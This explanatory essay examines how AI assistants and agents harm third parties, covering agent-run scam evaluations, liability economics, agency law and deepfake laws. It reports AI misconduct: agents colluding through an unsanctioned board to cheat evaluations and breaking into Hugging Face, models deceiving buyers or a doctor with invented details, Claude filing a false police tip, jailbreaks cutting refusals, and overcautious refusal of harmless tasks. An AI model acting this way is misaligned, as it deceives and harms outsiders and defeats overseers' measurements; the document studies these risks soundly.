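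The threshold formula doesn't help here. If "malicious" covers anyone who means to damage another person, q is 1 and the assistant should refuse to help with any exposé. If it covers only people who mean to do so wrongfully, someone has to decide what is wrongful before anyone can apply the formula. The formula also leaves out the surgeon's future patients, who are third parties too and would benefit from the exposé. Even a provider that approves of the exposé must decide whether to help with a paragraph about the surgeon's drinking or divorce.

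Less dramatic cases must be common, such as a scathing but truthful review, a memoir with a recognisable former husband in it, or a mother's search for a father who owes child support and doesn't want to be found. In most of the fraud, nudification and stalking cases in the evidence, however, hardly anyone who knew the facts would defend the user.

Models already differ widely when the user's purpose is plain. Jordan asked nine of them 60 questions that called for negative opinions about real institutions. In each question, Jordan named a kind of institution and an allegation, and asked the model to pick the one institution it thought the allegation fitted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol gave a straight answer 58.8% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. Jordan had picked questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused, so the rates would be higher for a typical set. An accusation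 without evidence is also easier to turn down than a documented exposé. But all nine models received the same questions with nothing concealed, so the differences must come from how their developers trained them to weigh a user's wish for a frank answer against the interests of the institution named.

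## Agents that make the calls and move the money

A swindler who gets a convincing letter from an assistant still has to send it, answer the reply and collect the money. An AI agent can do those jobs because it can use a phone line, a web browser or a payment app. In the invented phone fraud, the man played one recording to one grandmother. With an agent, he could supply a list of phone numbers and some recordings of grandchildren, then leave it to make the calls, respond to what each grandparent said and tell them where to send the money.

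### What changes when the system acts

When an agent acts instead of writing a draft for the user, fewer people get a chance to stop the harm. A user who reads a draft can decide not to use it, and a provider that notices a suspicious draft may still have time to close the account. An agent can cause the whole loss before anyone has looked at what it did.

Agents also let a swindler reach more people than he has time to talk to himself. Date Bait's chatbot only made the introductions before humans took over, but the dating-app studio that Anthropic caught used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

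Agents should make misuse easier to recognise in one respect, because they can hear from the victim what the user left out. The voice app received a single line of text, whereas an agent on the phone would hear the grandmother say that the money was for her rent. Whether that protects her depends on what the agent does with the information.

### Tests from 2024

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five kinds of phone scam, five times each. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of under 75 cents per success. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the experiment shows that the agent could carry out the steps but not that it could persuade anyone. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard the victim.

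GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle passwords, so Fang and colleagues had to work around its refusals. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models refused 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, using simulated tools so that the actions had no real effects. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the requests. Llama 3.1 405B refused 88.3%, the highest rate of any model tested, but its weights are open, so users can remove its refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%, but only 17% when the researchers used a standard trick for getting round safeguards. It then did the harmful tasks about as competently as harmless ones.

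### Newer agents

Those models are long out of date, and their successors are more capable but not always more cautious. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a test of 104 malicious computer tasks, such as leaking users' confidential information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of them when simply asked, five percentage points more than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers also used AI models to monitor the agents, and found that unsafe actions were much harder to catch than unsafe chatbot answers.

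Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents on a real phone with commercial apps. A person approved every step and blocked final actions such as sending an abusive comment. On 50 misuse tasks, the open-weight AutoGLM completed 96% and refused none, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6% and refused 76%. The paper counts anything that breaks certain laws and regulations as misuse, so some tasks, such as making posts that show off wealth, harm nobody in particular. Others plainly involve deceiving an outsider. Claude Opus 4.8 made up a medical history to get a prescription from an online doctor, in the case that gave the paper its title.

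In a larger set of tasks, nearly every agent did best at fraud, because many frauds need only ordinary steps such as sending a message. Most of the commercial agents also refused fraud less often than harassment, where the insult or threat appears in the request itself. Better understanding might not be enough to make agents refuse more often. GUI-Owl, a small open-weight model, identified 69% of the misuse instructions as harmful when asked to judge them, but refused none when asked to carry them out.

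### Free furniture, paid delivery

The most recent test concerns a common fraud on buy-and-sell sites, in which a seller offers something free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play the seller in 120 conversations each. The same model also played the buyer, who ranged from trusting to guarded, and no real money changed hands.

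| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 26 | 92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 12 | 17 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 78 |
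| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the 1,200 conversations were inconclusive, and 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, typically by the third exchange. That leaves a provider's monitors very little time to intervene. The payment rate is weak evidence of how human buyers would behave, because Squire told the models playing the buyers that they were in a simulation and wrote three of the four characters to be fairly easy to persuade. The guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a real and traceable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations that the seller went along with. Some seller models persuaded even this buyer by inventing a name or phone number.

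Squire's instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist. An honest person with a van could have written most of them, though few honest people would discourage a buyer from collecting a free item. The test therefore measures how models handle a suspicious dual-use request rather than an openly criminal one. But in 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 65 of its 78 conversations that ended in payment. In one of those 65, although it had no furniture or van, it answered that concern with "I do intend to deliver".

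Payment on delivery is a good way to handle this ambiguity. An honest seller risks little more than a wasted trip, while a swindler with nothing to deliver gets nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 settled on it in most of its conversations, often openly declining to follow the script. Sonnet and GPT mostly agreed to it only when the guarded buyer insisted, so the more trusting buyers, who needed protection most, usually paid in advance.

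Grok refused every time, even though much of the evidence on fake nudes and home addresses involves xAI's weak safeguards. Its refusals suggest that whether a model will run this scam depends more on how its developer trained it than on how hard the scam is to recognise.

Meta's Muse model often stopped to warn the buyer, but the Muse model playing the buyer sometimes dismissed the warning as a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to take control of an AI system. Developers train agents to ignore such text to protect their users. The same training might lead an agent to ignore a grandmother who begs it to stop, though Squire didn't test that.

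Running both sides of Squire's chats cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Scam workers had told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust, which is mostly text conversation. A romance scam would cost far more than Squire's three-exchange chats because it takes weeks of messages, but the dating-app studio evidently found long AI conversations worth paying for.

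### Criminals who already use agents

The clearest known case of an agent doing a criminal's work is an extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. One person used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped to decide which data to take, studied victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

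The user's standing instructions falsely said he was an authorised security tester. That could explain why Claude helped him search for weaknesses, as real testers do, but not why it wrote ransom notes threatening to expose employees' pay and donors' details. The purpose was evident from the text Claude was writing, as it was with the report on named Chinese citizens. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity after the user had already stolen the data.

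Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share that its scoring system rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude for preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered, but use was shifting towards that later stage. The least skilled users used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, which suggests that Claude supplied much of the expertise.

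The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't show that more people were attacked. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, and it designed the scoring system itself. If its investigators got better at finding or documenting serious attackers, the share would have risen even if attackers hadn't changed. The figures also cover only hacking, so they can't show whether fraudsters are moving from written help to agents.

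### Who answers for an agent

Courts developed agency law to settle disputes over human agents' dealings with strangers, long before software could act as an agent. The law defines a third party as anyone the agent deals with on the principal's behalf. If an AI agent called the grandmother, she would be a third party in this sense, but the student whose voice it used would not, because the agent never dealt with him.

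An agent's agreement binds the principal when the agent had authority to make it. Some authority is express, as when an owner tells an agent to sell a car. Some is implied, because the agent can reasonably assume the owner also wants the steps a sale requires, such as showing the car to buyers. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to believe reasonably that the agent may make the deal. This protects outsiders, who can't see the principal's private instructions. If an honest furniture seller's agent promised payment on delivery against the seller's orders, a court might hold the seller to the promise because the agent had apparent authority.

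A human agent who commits a wrong such as fraud is personally liable even if the principal ordered it, and the principal is liable too. An agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. A human assistant therefore has a right to refuse a swindler and a strong reason to do so, since she could be sued or go to prison. An AI agent has no money to pay damages and can't be imprisoned, so whether it refuses depends on its training.

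The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. On that view, a swindler who sends an AI agent to call the grandmother has defrauded her himself. He is clearly to blame under the law, but she may never find out who he is. She has little recourse against the provider under agency law, because the provider did not send the agent to call her.

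Businesses that deploy their own agents are easier to find. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law and economics to examine how well the usual methods of controlling human agents would work on AI. He doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Riedl and Desai compare implied authority with alignment, since both concern what an agent should do when its instructions are incomplete. They argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to the third parties an agent deals with, a central subject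 of agency law. That supports the complaint that alignment research overlooks third parties, though the problem may not be hard.

### Harms that no user wanted

Some of the most notable harms to outsiders in 2026 happened without a user seeking something at a stranger's expense. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting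 it. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI wanted an honest measurement of what its agents could do, and the agents failed to give it one. This was therefore a single-principal failure, although it also harmed another company.

The harm was smaller in Philadelphia, where a Claude model sent the police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and perform them (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page was a police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nearly twelve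 weeks later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such incidents as minimal, but a false tip can waste a detective's time or raise a family's hopes. Taken literally, the instruction allowed Claude to submit the form. A human assistant would have understood that trying out a website does not include giving the police false information, so in legal terms Claude misjudged its implied authority. Anthropic also bears some blame for giving such an open-ended instruction on live websites.

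In other cases, the model had wrong information about its environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

These incidents weaken the claim that harm to outsiders mainly reflects a conflict between them and the user, because agents that did what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted would have left Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police alone. In the claim's defense, agents with a firm regard for outsiders would plausibly have left Hugging Face alone too, however badly they misunderstood the test. That defense is weaker for the Philadelphia police, because Claude had reason to think it was in a simulation with no outsiders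 to harm.

Ordinary work carries a similar risk. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests in which the sign that a task would do harm appeared only on the agent's screen. Open-weight and flagship models went ahead in 71% to 92% of these tasks when they acted without reasoning first, and in 18% to 52% when they reasoned. When the researchers added a sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, the rate for general-purpose models fell to between 1% and 22%. These agents evidently gave a warning more weight when it came from the user, but that won't protect the target of a scam, because a swindler won't include one. Some proprietary models did much less harm, but one of them, Claude Opus 5, also stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks.

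Harms that no user wanted still seem rarer than deliberate misuse. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found no other incidents as severe as the four break-ins. By contrast, the 832 accounts were only some of those it banned for hacking in a year. The comparison is rough because it compares incidents with accounts, and mostly testing and training with customers' use. Unwanted harms can also be much more common under particular conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 attempts at a hacking challenge. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the challenge with internet access and the model's usual safeguards turned off.

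Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, and the institute no longer turns it on by default. The same restriction wouldn't work for agents that customers use to make calls and payments, because those agents have to be connected to do their work.

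## Economic and formal models of harm to outsiders

Most safeguards cost a provider far less than taking its agents off the internet would, but they still cost money, and the people they protect are seldom the provider's paying customers. Economists have long studied this situation, first for products such as guns and lawnmowers and more recently for online platforms.

### Who gains from a safeguard

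Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone affected. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the AI system. A system that imposes externalities, such as the grandmother's loss, can be directly aligned without being socially aligned.

In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the system is doing what he wants and has failed only at social alignment, though the public is just as polarised.

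Suppose that in one phone fraud the user gains $500 and the provider earns $20, while the victim loses $2,000. A safeguard that would have stopped the fraud costs the provider $100. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | +$500 | $0 | −$500 |
| Provider | +$20 | −$100 | −$120 |
| Victim | −$2,000 | $0 | +$2,000 |
| Total | −$1,480 | −$100 | +$1,380 |

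The safeguard leaves the three parties $1,380 better off in total, but the provider loses $120 by adopting it. A provider that considers only its own finances will leave it out, even if it wishes the victim no harm.

The total counts the swindler's $500 gain as a benefit. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, call the treatment of a criminal's gains debatable, and it can change whether the safeguard appears worthwhile. If the swindler gained the full $2,000 the victim lost, the total without the safeguard would be +$20, and adopting the safeguard would seem to make society $120 worse off. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a sensible calculation must exclude at least part of the swindler's gain. In the original example, excluding the $500 raises the safeguard's benefit to $1,880.

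Companies have more reason to prevent harm to their customers than to outsiders. Hay and Spier note that buyers will pay extra for a product that is less likely to injure them, so a well-functioning market supplies one. Outsiders have no such influence. In *The economics of platform liability*, Lefouili and Madio (2022) point out that a platform considers its current and potential users, but not people outside it. This supports the thesis to some extent, because competition pushes providers to fix failures that users notice but does nothing for outsiders. It explains why providers might neglect outsiders, but not why protecting them would be technically hard. Competition also does little about failures that users don't notice, such as a wrong answer that sounds right.

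On this theory, X should have protected many of the women in Grok's pictures, since they used the site themselves. Lefouili and Madio offer a reason it might not, which is that users' threats to leave a social network have little effect when they can't take their contacts with them.

### Why the victim can't buy protection

The victim can't easily buy the safeguard herself, because she doesn't know beforehand that she will be the victim or which voice app the swindler will choose. If she knew, any price between the $120 it costs the provider and the $2,000 it is worth to her would leave both of them better off. But if one person in 100,000 will lose $2,000 to users of a particular app, protection from that app is worth about 2 cents to each person beforehand, which is too little to justify negotiating.

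The contract between the provider and the user doesn't protect her either. The app's terms can forbid unauthorised cloning and make the user responsible for any damage, but a swindler will ignore them. The terms don't take away her right to sue, though, because, as Lefouili and Madio observe, a platform's terms can't shield it from claims by people who never agreed to those terms.

### Making the user or the provider pay

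Hay and Spier modelled who should pay when a manufacturer's product injures an outsider while someone else is using it. They find that the user alone should pay if he can afford to, because he will then take care, look for a product with good safety features, and buy it only if it is worth its full cost, including the harm to others. If he can't afford it, the manufacturer should usually cover the shortfall. For example, if an AI assistant caused $2,000 of harm and its user had only $300, the user would pay $300 and the provider would pay $1,700.

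Victims can seldom find a swindler, let alone collect from him, so the provider would usually owe the whole sum. It would then lose $1,980 on the fraud without the safeguard and $100 with it. When the provider owes nothing, the safeguard leaves it $120 worse off, so it will adopt the safeguard if it expects to pay the full $2,000 in more than 6% of cases.

Even 6% may be unrealistic, because victims report few scams and seldom know which tool the swindler used. Courts could award more than the actual loss to make up for the cases that never reach them. If only one victim in a hundred succeeds, damages above $12,000 would be enough.

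Hay and Spier also found a serious problem with making the manufacturer pay. A manufacturer that can't tell which customers will cause harm passes the cost on to all of them. Suppose an app has 1,000 customers, including 10 swindlers who each cause $2,000 of harm. The manufacturer owes $20,000, or $20 per customer. If half of the 990 honest customers leave because the app isn't worth another $20 to them, the charge for each remaining customer rises to about $40, and more honest customers leave. The swindlers expect to make $500 each, so they stay. In such a market, society can be better off if the manufacturer pays nothing.

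That result assumes that the manufacturer can do nothing to prevent the harm. Hua and Spier (2024) drop this assumption in *Holding Platforms Liable*. Their platform charges safe and harmful businesses for access, and it can catch more of the harmful ones by spending more on detection. When harmful businesses can't pay for the damage and the platform isn't liable either, the platform spends nothing on detection, because harmful businesses are paying customers. In the basic model, the victims use the platform but have no say in the dealings that hurt them. The results would be the same for victims who had never used the platform.

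Hua and Spier find that the platform should often pay less than the full harm. For harmful businesses that can pay nothing at all, their formula reduces to

damages = d − (α_b − α_g) / θ_b

Here d is the harm, α_b and α_g are what access is worth to a harmful and a safe business, and θ_b is the probability that a harmful business causes the harm. In the phone fraud, access is worth $520 to the swindler, who pays $20 for it and so gains $500. Suppose access is worth $20 to an honest customer and the swindler is certain to cause the harm. The damages are then $2,000 − $500 = $1,500. After subtracting the $20 it earned, the provider loses $1,480, which equals the combined loss of the victim, the swindler and the provider. Damages of $2,000 would make the provider spend too much on detection if the swindler's gain counts as a benefit, but would be right if it doesn't.

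*Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) argues that the economic analysis needs updating for harms that reach beyond a platform's own network, wrongdoers who can't pay, and AI that can monitor users. All three apply to voice apps and chatbots. But platform liability fails when the provider is as hard to reach as the wrongdoer, as many nudification sites are, or when the wrongdoer runs an open-weight model himself. Lefouili and Madio discuss "gatekeeper liability", which makes a company pay if it could have stopped the wrongdoing by withdrawing its support. For a nudification site, the gatekeeper might be a payment company or an app store.

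### How liability can cause over-refusal

A provider that pays for every misuse but not for needless refusals has a reason to refuse whenever in doubt. Lefouili and Madio expect platforms in this position to remove lawful material in a grey area, and they cite evidence collected at Stanford Law School that internet companies already do.

Suppose a voice clone is worth $320 to an honest customer, who pays $20 for it, and each misuse costs a victim $2,000. If the provider must help everyone or refuse everyone, helping is better overall until about 14% of requests are malicious. But the provider earns only $20 per request, so if it is liable for all the harm, it will start refusing everyone once 1% of requests are malicious. Between 1% and 14%, it will refuse everyone even though helping everyone would be better overall.

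Hua and Spier seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When their platform sometimes blocks safe businesses by mistake, the best level of liability stays the same or rises. The platform loses a customer with each mistake, which makes it less willing to look for harmful businesses. The conclusions differ because of pricing. Hua and Spier's platform charges safe businesses everything that access is worth to them, so it loses that full amount when it turns one away. A voice app that charges every customer $20 loses only $20 when it refuses a patient who is about to lose his voice, even if access is worth far more to him. Assistants often charge a flat subscription or nothing, so over-refusal is probably the greater danger for them.

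A negligence rule would reduce that danger, because the provider would pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it would pay however careful it was. Under negligence, a provider that had adopted the safeguard could help people in doubtful cases without paying for every customer who lied. Hua and Spier, in *Platform Liability Rules*, find that both rules lead platforms to take efficient precautions. When the victims are bystanders and customers pay for the service, negligence keeps more customers on the platform. When the service is free, the two rules retain customers equally well. The drawback of negligence is that a court has to decide what reasonable care means for a new kind of product, and the victim has to prove that the provider fell short.

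*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes encouraging developers to join a system of private oversight by protecting them from tort claims (lawsuits for damages over wrongs such as negligence) when users misuse their models. Developers would still have to obey statutes such as consumer protection laws. Without that tort liability, the provider in the phone fraud example would again lose $120 by adopting the safeguard, and the victim's protection would depend on whether the private overseers required it.

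### Taxes and standards

Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans for activities that cause some harm but are still worthwhile, and they note that the revenue can go to the people harmed. A $20 tax on every cloned voice would probably reduce the number of clones. But the provider would owe the same tax on an honest customer's clone with or without the safeguard, so the tax would give the provider little reason to adopt it. Hay and Spier similarly conclude that a tax on a product can bring sales down to the right level but doesn't by itself make manufacturers build safer products or users take more care.

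A tax on each fraud would work better, but officials would have to trace the fraud to the app, just as a victim's lawyer would. A subsidy of slightly more than $120 would persuade the provider to adopt the safeguard without any tracing, though taxpayers might object to paying companies to stop assisting fraud.

Enforcing a standard doesn't require tracing a fraud either. A regulator can test whether an app asks for a spoken consent phrase, as Consumer Reports did, and fine the company if the app doesn't. The provider will comply if it expects the fine to exceed $120.

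Deciding what to require is harder. Hua and Spier doubt that regulators can set uniform safety standards for platforms, because business models vary and the technology changes quickly. A consent phrase suits a voice app but is no use for a chatbot that writes friendly messages for a romance scammer. Companies also know more about the costs than regulators do. A provider that meets the standard has no legal reason to do more. Lefouili and Madio add that strict rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply and have years of user data to train their detection software.

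Korinek and Balwit would also impose some norms directly on AI systems, so that a dishonest company couldn't instruct its system to ignore them. This works only if the company can't remove the norms, and a company can remove them from an open-weight model. For voice apps that lack a consent check, an ordinary standard still looks like the best remedy.

### A bystander and no swindler

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies what an assistant can do to outsiders when nobody means any harm, whereas in every earlier case someone gained by misusing a product. A simulated user, a bystander and an assistant share a gridworld, a small board of squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, and neither gains anything if the other fails. The assistant learns to help the user, and its reward doesn't depend on what happens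 to the bystander.

One version of the assistant doesn't try to work out what the user wants. It learns to increase her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions determine what happens next. Researchers have proposed this as a way to build helpful assistants without the risk of misreading people's goals. In symbols, a person's empowerment in situation s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the series of actions she takes over the next few steps and S′ is the situation that results. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose them. If her actions can reliably take her to any of four squares, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With two squares it is 1 bit, and if boxes hem her in completely it is 0. Yang and colleagues approximate this by assuming that people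 move at random, because the assistant doesn't know how the user will act.

Their theorem compares the trained assistant with a reference assistant, which in the experiments acts at random. It concerns actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, raising her future empowerment by at least δ_U and lowering the bystander's by at least δ_B. The symbol η measures how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, with later steps counting for less. The symbol ε_out is the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. The bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference assistant if

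η δ_B > ε_out

The proof essentially subtracts the most the bystander could gain from the least he could lose. Suppose the trained assistant takes three more of these actions than the reference assistant, and each harms the bystander by at least 0.5, so he loses at least 1.5. If everything else the assistant does benefits him by at most 1, he is at least 0.5 worse off. If it could benefit him by 2, the theorem doesn't determine whether he gains or loses overall.

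The condition already assumes that harmful actions are frequent and other benefits small, so the result doesn't prove that assistants will harm bystanders. The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't appear in the condition. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment has a reason to take an action that helps her slightly, however much it harms the bystander.

### How often bystanders lost influence

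The first version of the paper showed the effect on a few example layouts. A revised version tested 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, 100 for each of four capability levels. It also tested an assistant that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant acting at random.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant that widens the user's options | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
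|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without occupying a square | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capability did not always make things worse for the bystander. When the option-widening assistant could move any box, not just those beside it, its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often.

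The two assistants differed most when they could freeze the bystander for three steps. The one that inferred the user's goal was worse for the bystander, freezing him repeatedly, perhaps because his movements interfered with its plans. The option-widening assistant had less reason to freeze him, since its calculations already assumed that he moved at random.

The harm took several forms. In one layout the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal square. In another the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing him would not have helped the user. Whether this second case counts as harm depends on the baseline. The trained assistant left the bystander worse off than an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident, but no worse off than he would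 have been with no assistant. An absent assistant also can't block anyone's path, so the rates measured against that baseline could be quite different.

These percentages do not estimate how often deployed assistants harm bystanders. The grids are tiny, and the program that generated them placed boxes around the user at the start, so helping her meant moving obstacles in a cramped space. The simulated bystander followed a fixed navigation method and could not complain, negotiate or go somewhere else. The simulated assistants also had no information about human social norms, whereas developers train ChatGPT and Claude on human writing and tell them to consider third parties. The experiments show that an assistant can harm bystanders when its objective omits them, but they do not measure how far the training of real assistants corrects that omission.

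### Harm without a malicious user

The model still widens the class of harms that the thesis might cover. Suppose a patient asks an agent to get her an early appointment and keep her options open. It books slots at four clinics and cancels three of them the night before, too late for anyone else to take them, so three other patients wait longer. The user did not ask for that or know about it, so this isn't user-directed harm, and screening users for bad intentions would not have prevented it. The agent also did not obviously fail her, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face clearly failed OpenAI, which wanted an honest test.

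Whether the agent failed her depends on what she would have thought of the cancelled slots. Korinek and Balwit note that most people care about others to some extent, so their own goals include concern for outsiders. If she would have been embarrassed, the agent misjudged what she wanted, and better direct alignment would have helped the other patients. If she would not have minded, the other patients needed protection from something other than direct alignment.

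### When the assistant serves several people

One way to protect the bystander is to make him a principal too. Yang and colleagues tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 of the 110 layouts they generated for this test, the assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. Counting both people increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's rewards for reaching his goal rose, but the user's fell.

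The assistant then needs to know how much weight to give each person. Yang and colleagues weighted them equally and acknowledged having no correct answer to check this against. Equal weights might suit two flatmates but not a nurse on duty and a visitor standing in her way.

Economists call a rule that combines people's interests in this way a social welfare function. Korinek and Balwit describe one that adds up everyone's welfare and another that depends only on the welfare of the worst-off person. Both can conflict with what a majority wants, and majority preferences can be inconsistent. When three people rank three options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under modest conditions, the only method of combining rankings that avoids every such problem is to let one person decide.

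Korinek and Balwit would have AI systems follow the rankings that nearly everyone shares, and they accept that society hasn't settled the rest. This is enough to rule out the phone fraud, because nearly everyone would rather the grandmother kept her money. It doesn't help an assistant decide how much of a surgeon's private life a reporter may expose. It also permits some large losses to outsiders. A company whose AI system wins customers from a rival may cost the rival far more than $2,000, and most societies allow that.

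## Laws that speak for the people harmed

Legislatures often have to decide how much people may harm others in pursuing their own aims. The grandmother can't instruct the voice app, but lawmakers can punish the man who uses it against her and fine the company that offers it to him. They can do this without knowing in advance whom he will target, whereas she would have to know that she would be the victim before she could buy protection herself.

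A law can place duties on users, on the providers of tools or on the platforms where the results appear. Laws against users are the oldest, and the phone fraud would have been a crime long before anyone could clone a voice. But they only work if the police can find the user. Providers and platforms are usually easier to find. They seldom intend the harm, though, so lawmakers have to decide how much care to require of them.

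### Making and publishing fake nudes

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the main federal law on fake nudes, binds both users and platforms. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a realistic intimate fake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three when the image shows a child. The Act also bans threatening to publish a fake, but it doesn't ban making one, so a man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it on his own computer has not broken this law.

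The Act takes its definition of an intimate image from an older statute, and that definition covers nudity and sexual acts. Many of the pictures Grok made in January showed women in bikinis, and publishing those would not have been a crime under the Act, no matter how strongly the women objected.

Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice-and-removal obligations for platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. That person must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that they did not consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a platform that doesn't comply.

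The FTC's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026) tells victims to report a platform that misses the 48-hour removal deadline. Grok posted its pictures on X, where many of the woman's own followers could have seen them well before that deadline.

The Senate passed another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, in January 2026. It would let victims sue the people who made or shared a fake, without having to persuade a prosecutor to act. In England and Wales, a law passed in 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody publishes it. The British government said in January 2026 that it would also criminalise supplying nudification tools.

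### Europe's ban on the tools

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added a ban on nudification to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. From 2 December 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

The ban can also cover a general-purpose system such as Grok if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

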